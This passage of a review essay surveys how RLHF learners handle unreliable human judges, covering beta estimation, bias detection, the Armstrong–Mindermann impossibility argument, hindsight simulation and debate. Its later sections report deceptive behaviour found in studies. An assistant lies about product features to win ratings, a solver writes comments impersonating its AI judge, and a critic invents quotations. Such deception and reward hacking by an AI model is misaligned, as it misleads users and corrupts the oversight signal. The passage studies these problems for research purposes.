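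The advantage depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows, as they do in the Bradley–Terry formula. A judge who sees every difference perfectly but presses the wrong button a fifth of the time errs as often at a gap of 2 as at a gap of 0.5. The learner also had every judge's exact beta, and no judge had a systematic bias.

### Reliability by kind of feedback

The same person may be good at comparing two routes but bad at demonstrating one with awkward controls. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues therefore estimate a separate beta for each kind of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Comparisons alone cannot separate beta from the size of the value gap, as Xing proved, so the researchers set practice tasks and tell the person what reward to pursue. The learner knows the true gaps in these tasks and can look for the beta that makes the person's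 feedback most probable.

After 20 pieces of practice feedback from simulated people, the learner did about as well as if it had known the true beta. When those people were unreliable, it did much better than a learner that fixed beta at 1.

Overestimating beta did more damage than underestimating it. If a judge picks an option that is worse by 1, a learner that assumes a beta of 1 gives that choice a probability of 27% under the true reward. A learner that assumes a beta of 10 gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake can make it nearly rule out the true reward. Underestimating beta mainly makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

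Other tests simulated people with systematic faults. Fitting beta helped when these people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, a learner with an exact model of the fault often did far better.

In a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations by steering across slippery ground, fitting beta improved what the learner inferred from those demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because fitting beta led it to request comparisons.

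Reliability can also depend on how close an action is to the best one. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models the chance of praise as a bell curve centred on the judge's favourite action, and the learner estimates the curve's width from the feedback. The model therefore allows for judges who sometimes praise a poor action or criticise the best one. The researchers tested this with 40 students and a lamp with ten brightness levels. The learner needed 6.0 steps on average to find a student's preferred level for an activity such as reading. An older method, which assumed a fixed error rate of 10% and expected praise only for the favourite level, needed 8.2 steps. Students who set the lamp themselves needed 7.9. The two learning methods differ in more than whether the error rate is fixed or estimated, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came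 from estimating it.

### Specialists

A doctor may judge medical advice very well and computer code poorly, so a single beta for each person is often too crude. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets beta depend on both the judge and the pair of options. Each of the four simulated judges was most reliable about one region of behaviour and less reliable further from it. The table shows the average final score of agents trained on the judges' comparisons, with the standard deviation over five runs.

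| Who answers each question | Simulated walking | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| A judge chosen at random | 259 ± 186 | 396 ± 338 |
| The judge who knows most about that pair | 890 ± 95 | 756 ± 334 |

Asking the right specialist more than tripled the walking score. The gain on the pole task is less certain because the runs varied so much.

Some pairs require knowledge that no single judge has. Two programs that calculate drug doses might be such a pair if the doctor can't read the code and the programmer doesn't know the right dose. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these pairs by choosing pairs of similar options. This raised the walking score to 950 but cut the pole score to 580, possibly because many of the similar pairs taught the agent little. When they combined this rule with a preference for pairs on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the walking score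 was 939 and the pole score was 794.

The simulation gave the learner each judge's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this isn't possible with real people, and leave estimating expertise to later work.

### Detecting biased choices

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) estimate the reliability of each label separately, using a language model to detect bias. They illustrate this with the Linda problem from psychology. People read about a woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. A language model given the question and the chosen answer may recognise the fallacy, even without any information about the judge.

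The detector gives each choice a number D, its estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A logistic function turns this into the label's beta:

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which beta falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. For their main dataset, the researchers used a θ of 0.4 and a k of 30, chosen by accuracy on separate questions. With these values, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a beta of 0.998 and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002, so the function is close to a step from 1 to 0 at θ.

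Suppose a question has one label for the correct answer and three for the biased one. A Bradley–Terry fit to these labels ranks the correct answer higher if its label's beta is more than three times that of each biased label. This doesn't require high confidence from the detector. If D is 0.35 for the correct choice and 0.45 for the biased one, the betas are 0.82 and 0.18, which is enough to outweigh three biased labels but not five.

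The main dataset has about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. For this experiment, the researchers wrote the labels themselves instead of collecting them from human judges. They took the least biased option as the correct answer and the most biased one as its rival. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the result on 2,900 new questions. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the new questions correctly.

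| Labels for the correct and the biased answer | Correct after training, beta fixed at 1 | Correct after training, beta from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 and 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, other fixed betas and random ones also left the model right only about 2% of the time. A fixed beta rescales every reward gap by the same factor, so the model still learns to follow the majority of labels. The detector's weights also improved a second language model from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training the first model with these weights did not significantly change its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

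The pattern was similar on a smaller dataset of 205 questions, with 49.2% correct against 9–10% for fixed weights. The 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant, with only 21 test questions. On the same dataset, Horter and colleagues tried scoring only how likely each question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the judge chose. The model then got only 9.4% right, because every label on a question had the same beta. Finding the questions that people tend to get wrong is therefore not enough, because some judges get them right and their labels are the most useful.

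The detector for the main dataset was a small language model. It was given both answers, in both orders, and picked the more biased one. On separate questions it was right 82.2% of the time, and a stronger model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was right 98.0% of the time on the small dataset. The 82.2% was measured after a calibration step, in which the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check the detector and reversed its scores for any bias it consistently got wrong. So the method still needed a few hundred labelled examples.

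Results depended heavily on whether the detector recognised the bias. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85% of the time, the model's accuracy after training was over 80 points higher than with fixed weights. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Fixed weights left the model almost always wrong, so on those four biases it was probably much worse after training than before, though Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a useless detector did no more damage than fixed weights did.

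They also added random errors to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and calculated that the weights would still do more good than harm on average. The calculation covered only the weights, and they didn't retrain a model, so the results for individual biases are better evidence.

The experiment was also easier than ordinary RLHF because every question had at least one correct label for the detector to favour. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the detector's verdicts, so it is unclear how much the other labels contributed.

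### Silencing a judgement and reversing it

Many preference datasets contain only one label for each pair. If that label is wrong, a beta near zero stops the reward model from learning the mistake. But it doesn't teach the model the correct answer, because no beta between 0 and 1 favours the option the judge rejected.

Suppose 100 judges compare the queen sacrifice with the quiet move, and 97 prefer the quiet move. To rank the sacrifice higher, the learner must give the other three judges' choices a beta more than 32 times as large as the beta for the 97. If all 100 prefer the quiet move, no set of weights can put the sacrifice ahead. The learner can set every beta to zero, but then it has no evidence about this pair, and the reward model will score the sacrifice by what it learned from other positions, where losing the queen was usually bad.

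Giving wrong judgements no weight can be enough if other judgements reveal the aim and the learner can work out the consequences itself, as the chess learner did when it knew about the judge's short foresight. An ordinary reward model can't do this because it scores each move directly.

A judge who is right only 10% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers. Reversing them requires a negative beta. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a beta for each judge, which can be positive, close to zero or negative. In simulations where reliable judges outnumbered those who were consistently wrong, the method told the two apart about 99% of the time.

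It relies on that majority, because changing the sign of every reward and every beta leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If 97 of 100 judges are wrong about sacrifices, a learner that assumes the majority is right will reverse the judgements of the three who are right. Hosseini and colleagues also give each judge a single beta for all questions, but the chess judge scored the quiet move correctly and misjudged the other two. To reverse only the judgements about deep sacrifices, the learner would need outside evidence that people usually misjudge them. In chess, it could get this evidence by playing out some of the games. The labelled examples that Horter and colleagues used to correct their detector served the same purpose.

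Horter and colleagues acknowledge that even reducing a judgement's weight risks paternalism, because a language model then determines which of a person's explicit choices are trusted. They reply that they do this only where psychological experiments have long shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, another bias in their data. The sunk cost fallacy means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who finishes a course they no longer enjoy may be making that mistake, or may care about finishing what they start.

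## How far a judge's values can be separated from the judge's errors

The corrections described so far all rely on something the learner already knows about the judge, such as how many moves ahead a chess player looks or which choices psychologists count as biased. Ideally, a learner would discover both the judge's aims and the judge's limits from the judgements alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations. Their argument is about actions, but it also applies to judgements because giving a judgement is an action.

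### Five explanations of the same moves

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the person wants, and the planner covers everything that turns those wants into actions, including knowledge, foresight and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case for the learner, in which it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

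A chess player might reject queen sacrifices that force checkmate in six moves but accept those that force it on the next move. At least five explanations fit this behavior.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What an agent serving that aim would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems best for this aim | Play the deep sacrifice |
| To lose | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems worst for this aim | Lose on purpose |
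| To make exactly the moves they make | Always succeeds | Copy the player |
| To avoid exactly the moves they make | Always fails | Play anything else |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Anything at all |

The explanations agree on every move the player will ever make, so watching more games can't rule any of them out. A learner can often reduce ordinary ambiguity about a reward by observing a rational person in new surroundings. That doesn't work here, because any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and simply outputs the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Everitt and colleagues, that no policy is safe for the agent, because for every policy there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

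### Why simplicity does not pick out the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability.

Every explanation of the player's moves has to contain enough information to reproduce them. One explanation is that the player wants to make exactly those moves. Its reward is 1 for the move the player makes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the move with the highest reward. This explanation contains little beyond the moves themselves, so it is at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. A programmer can turn an explanation in which the player wants to win into one in which the player wants to lose by putting one minus sign in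 front of the reward and another inside the planner. The two programs are almost the same length. A difference of a few bits could still decide between them, but which program is shorter depends on the programming language, and no amount of data would correct a wrong choice.

The proof assumes a language in which such small changes take little code. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

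Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the right explanation of a real person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the right explanation is only as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still doesn't single it out. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

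People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A learner can't get these from behaviour alone. Ordinary RLHF already makes one such assumption, since it treats a choice as a sign that the judge values the chosen option more, which is enough to rule out the chess player who wants to lose. The argument leaves open how few such assumptions a learner needs before it can infer the rest from data.

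### Where the missing assumptions could come from

A learner can consider a short list of faults drawn from psychology instead of every possible planner. Some of these faults make a person's values easier to infer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person standing near a hole. A rational person moves away whatever their aims, but an optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so the learner can tell which reward that is.

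But the learner may choose the wrong fault from the list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant using that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

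A more general assumption is that people ration their attention sensibly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that under this assumption, a person's choices across several environments yield a set of inequalities that their aims and their cost of attention must satisfy. The learner can use these to infer both together, but it gets a range of possible answers.

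Tasks with a known aim can also help separate a judge's values from the judge's errors. Economists have a similar problem, because the same choices can fit many combinations of rewards, beliefs and patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known, as with a server in a sports match who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Developers could pay a chess judge to find winning moves, measure how many moves ahead the judge sees, and use that measurement to interpret the judge's other verdicts. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings.

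Stated reasons and response times may also help. Stated reasons are evidence only if people usually know their reasons and report them honestly. If a judge says "I didn't see the checkmate", most listeners would accept that the low score was a mistake, but speaking is also behaviour, and a player who wants to lose and always acts against their own aims would say the same words. Response times need a similar assumption, because a long pause can mean that two options are close in value or that the difference is hard to see.

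Evidence from inside a judge's mind could do more to separate values from errors. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. To learn this from a human Alice's brain, someone would first have to know what its signals stand for.

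### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's planner from examples instead of taking it from psychology. They knew about the impossibility argument, so they added assumptions. In both versions of their method, they assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also told the program what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person is close to rational, so they first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

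The people were simulated, and they walked through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were 12 kinds of person, including the short-sighted, the overconfident and those who gave in to temptation, each with and without random errors. The learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known aims, it was told the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained when it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

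| Simulated person | Network, assumes no errors | Network, assumes random errors | Network, learns from known aims | Network, starts from perfect planning | Exact planner, assumes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| No errors | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Gives in to temptation | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
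| Gives in to temptation, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by 7 to 10 points. It brought no gain for short-sighted people without random errors, who most resemble the chess judge. The neural network was also an imperfect planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using it was much larger than the gain from learning people's faults. For all six kinds of person without random errors, an exact planner that assumed no faults did better than either learning method. The exact planner's average is lower because it did very badly on some people who made random errors. The study did not include an exact planner that allows for random errors, which would be the fairest comparison.

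When the researchers left out the initial training on perfect planning and gave the learner no known aims, the agent obtained less than 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it got 72% of an error-free person's moves right, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. This is expected from the impossibility argument, since a learner can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want. Testing a judge model only by how well it predicts the judge could therefore miss such mistakes.

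### How exact the judge model must be

If a learner must assume something about the judge, the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues constructed a worst case in which a tiny mismatch ruins the inference. Roughly, a person likes low settings on a dial but is also strangely drawn to one very narrow band of high settings. The band is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks it, so a model that leaves it out is almost exactly right. But if the learner's data happen to consist of one choice from that band, the learner infers that the person likes high settings.

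Their simulations were more reassuring. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal past dangerous squares or stop at a safer place worth less, and 30% of steps went in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of a wrong step, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the mismatch. The same held for simulated Lunar Lander pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training.

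Their guarantee, which limits the error in the reward in proportion to the mismatch, can be very weak. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is really 0.97. With five possible actions and rewards of up to 3, the researchers' formula only guarantees that the mismatch in behaviour is below

2 × 5 × 3 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.03) = 500

which is far too large to be useful. (The guarantee for belief models had a similar weakness.) The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

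Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic than Hong and colleagues, whose measure of the distance between rewards they consider misleading. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale on which 0 means the same ranking and 1 the opposite ranking, with unrelated rewards at about 0.5. They prove that any error, however small, in the assumed discount factor or in the assumptions about what the person thinks their actions lead to can put the learned reward about as far from the true one on this scale as an unrelated reward would be.

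Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 98 points for entering a room and gains 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the visit is worth −98 + 0.98 × 100 = 0, so a learner that assumes this factor can multiply these points by a million and add them to the reward it infers without changing any behaviour it predicts. If the true factor is 0.99, each visit is worth 1 point, or a million after the multiplication. An agent that plans with the true factor will then walk in and out of the room and ignore everything the person cares about.

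These results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, and a single bad case can break their guarantee. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which ruled out an imaginary room. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward remains among them. A reward model built from a large neural network can represent far more varied rewards than one number can, so the simulations may be a poor guide to it.

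Discounting matters less when a judge compares two complete answers, because each answer counts as a whole run. An earlier theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) is more relevant there. It shows that a learner that assumes random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind will still find the best action if, in every situation, the person chooses that action more often than any other. Choosing it 40% of the time is enough, for example, if the alternatives get 35% and 25%. A judge who rejects nine deep sacrifices out of ten does not meet this condition. The learner can recover the whole ranking of policies only if its model of the person is correct in everything except beta. Even that tolerance assumes unlimited data. With limited data, overestimating beta substantially worsened the results in the simulations of practice feedback.

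People can also become better judges while the learner is watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, considers two kinds of improving person. One kind has an average loss, compared with the best action, that shrinks towards zero over time. The learner can assume that this person's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the situation is always the same, the learner's total loss is then at most 1 greater than the person's. But the learner can't find out how much the person likes the alternatives. For example, someone who always orders the same dish may prefer it only slightly or may hate all the others.

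The other kind of person keeps making random errors. They more often choose the options they currently think are better, and their opinion gradually approaches the truth. With enough observations, a learner that knows beta can recover the strength of every preference by counting choices. If someone picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, and beta is 1, they value thrillers more than comedies by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that for such a person a learner can also match behaviour and find the best action efficiently. In both models, people eventually find out what is good for them, but a judge who never sees how the sacrifice turns out may not.

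### Who decides that a judgement was an error

Usually nobody observes what a judge would say with full information and enough thought, so someone has to guess, and people use different standards for guessing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions also affects how people describe their own values. Asking the judge which verdicts were mistakes helps, but the answer may depend on how and when the judge is asked.

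One reason to defer to the stated judgement is that a false correction is hard to detect. If the learner wrongly decides that a judge dislikes sacrifices only because they are short-sighted, every later rejection will seem to confirm it. The judge also can't dispute an adjustment they never see, which adds to the worry about paternalism.

Another reason is what a powerful agent might do if it believes people are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Milli and colleagues' argument that a robot serving people well should not blindly obey them when they are irrational, but they point out that such a robot would take control away from people. In their model, an agent can leave a person alone or change what the person does and appears to want. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10. The agent could instead make the person want something very easy to provide, which would be worth 100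 if the new wants count as genuine and 5 if they don't. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that they count, interfering has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, so it interferes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not represent a person's mental integrity or right to decide for themselves.

The case for interpreting starts from the fact that deferring also involves an interpretation. Ordinary RLHF treats systematic errors as preferences, so the chess judge who wants to win ends up with an agent that makes showy captures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that a learned reward doesn't measure people's welfare without an account of how their choices relate to it. It may also be unclear which preference to defer to. A smoker who says they want to quit expresses one preference by smoking and another by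 what they say, and an agent can't follow both.

As a compromise, the AI could defer to judges about what matters and correct them about what will happen. Most chess players would agree in advance that overlooking a forced checkmate is an error, but few would let a program tell them that they ought to enjoy sacrifices. A verdict often mixes values and predictions, though, so the AI has to act without being sure which it is correcting. In the invented position, the sacrifice wins 90% of games and the quiet move 55%. Suppose the sacrifice is worth 0.90 to a judge who simply wants to win and nothing to one who truly hates losing the queen, while the quiet move is worth 0.55 to both. The AI should then overrule the judge and play the sacrifice only if it is more than 61% sure that the judge simply wants to win (0.55/0.90). How sure it is will depend partly on the judge's verdicts and partly on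 the assumptions its developers gave it.

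## Improving the judgement instead of modelling it

When the chess judge rejects the queen sacrifice, a learner has to guess whether the judge wants to win. If someone shows the judge the checkmate it leads to and asks again, the learner has much less to guess. Developers can change what judges know, when they judge or how they compare options, or they can have a program judge instead. Most of these methods are meant to bring an option's apparent value closer to its true value, so that the learner needs fewer assumptions about the judge.

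### Judging after the consequences

Someone who rates advice right after reading it must predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. When a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a good picture and gives the assistant a high rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge see the consequences before rating. Waiting for real consequences would take time and could harm people, so a language model simulates what the customer decides and how the purchase turns out.

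The simulator computes the result of a purchase without using the conversation as input. The assistant can still influence which television the customer buys, but praising a bad television doesn't improve the result of buying it.

In the main experiment, the assistant knew the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the features. The true value of the conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a conversation scored 0.8 if the customer paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800.

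A large language model played the customer, the simulator and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When it judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but true value fell below zero. When it judged after learning whether the product met the requirement, both rose.

The team then recruited 200 people to try two finished assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the team used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

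| | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, so a trial that stopped there would have missed the difference.

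The method replaces some of the judge's errors with the simulator's. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do less harm because, unlike the judge's, they don't depend on what the assistant says. If the simulator gets one outcome in ten wrong at random, it still exposes most false claims. But if it wrongly predicts that one brand's televisions always break, the assistant will learn to steer customers away from that brand.

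Outcomes were easy to simulate in this shop because a table listed every feature of every product. No such table exists for a pension plan, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. People in the trial who didn't buy anything also got no new information, so their second rating couldn't show whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

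### Showing the judge what is wrong

A judge can also get help without waiting for an outcome. In the invented chess position, an adviser could show the judge the reply that punishes the showy capture. Following a line of play is much easier than finding it, so the judge may be able to check advice they could never have come up with. Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

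Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic.

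| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point improvement in the study by Carro and colleagues probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below the other. The 9-point difference in final accuracy is a more reliable estimate, and is close to the 10 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

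A single adviser can talk judges out of a correct answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of the judges who were right at first were still right after the adviser argued for the wrong answer. When judges started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, 75% changed to the right answer. The advice was somewhat more persuasive when it was true, but a judge with only one adviser still depends heavily on that adviser being right. RLHF usually puts judges in a similar position, since they read an answer and the reasons given for it, and nobody argues the other side.

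Even after debate, judges were wrong in 30% of cases in one study and 42% in the other. Pooling several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of them.

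Help can also move people from a right answer to a wrong one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question on which three people working alone all chose the correct option, A. Three others saw an AI's breakdown of the question into smaller ones, which included the opinion that B was better overall, and all three chose B. They also took longer, 57 to 347 seconds compared with 27 to 80 for the people working alone. The researchers picked this example from the items where help had changed answers most, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people checking an AI they knew to be mostly right, also concludes that useful help is hard to provide.

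The risk is probably greatest where the helper is worse than the judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI fact-checker was significantly less accurate than human raters on the claims where it was less confident. Its verdicts on those claims might mislead people, although the web pages and quotations it found could still be useful.

### When a critic helps

Debate needs two advocates, but a single critic who objects to a proposed answer may be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of stronger and weaker AI models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct.

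In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer's defence. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct answers and wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The judge's rate of accepting them fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. This matters because training reinforces the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

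The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. There it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must know something the judge doesn't, and the judge must check what it says. They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

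Checking a critic's objections can make a judge more accurate. As an invented example, suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. A judge who always follows the critic judges 80% of the answers correctly. If the judge instead checks each objection, accepting all the valid ones and rejecting two thirds of the false ones, that rises to 90%.

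One round of criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and letting both sides reply made no measurable difference. This reduces the work needed, at least when the critic isn't trained to win.

AI judges seem to benefit less reliably from full debates than people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

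### Training with a critic

During training, a system has many chances to discover what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge replaces human judges.) They trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each final answer was right. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

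In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution after reading the criticism. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was one minus that share.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell after an early peak. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before.

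| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. This is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop there.

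The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured lengthy arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate, although the solver began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

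Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end with the critic fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. Even when the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly. Training with a critic also takes longer, because only half of the practice goes into solving problems and the model has to learn in smaller steps to keep the contest stable.

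### Training the judges

Even judges who know all the facts may compare options differently from how the learner assumes, which distorts what it learns. The usual assumption is that they compare clips by total reward, but Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose so that their choices fit the learner's formula.

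Participants watched a delivery van on a grid. The van lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for picking up a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose the van starts ten moves from the destination. In clip A it drives three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, and in clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

| | Points in the clip | Best possible total from the start | Regret |
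|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 + 50 − 13 = 35 | 5 |
| Clip B | −3 | −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 | 0 |

A judge who adds up points prefers A, and a judge who considers regret prefers B, even though both want the same thing. A learner that assumes the wrong method of judging could infer that driving away from the destination is good.

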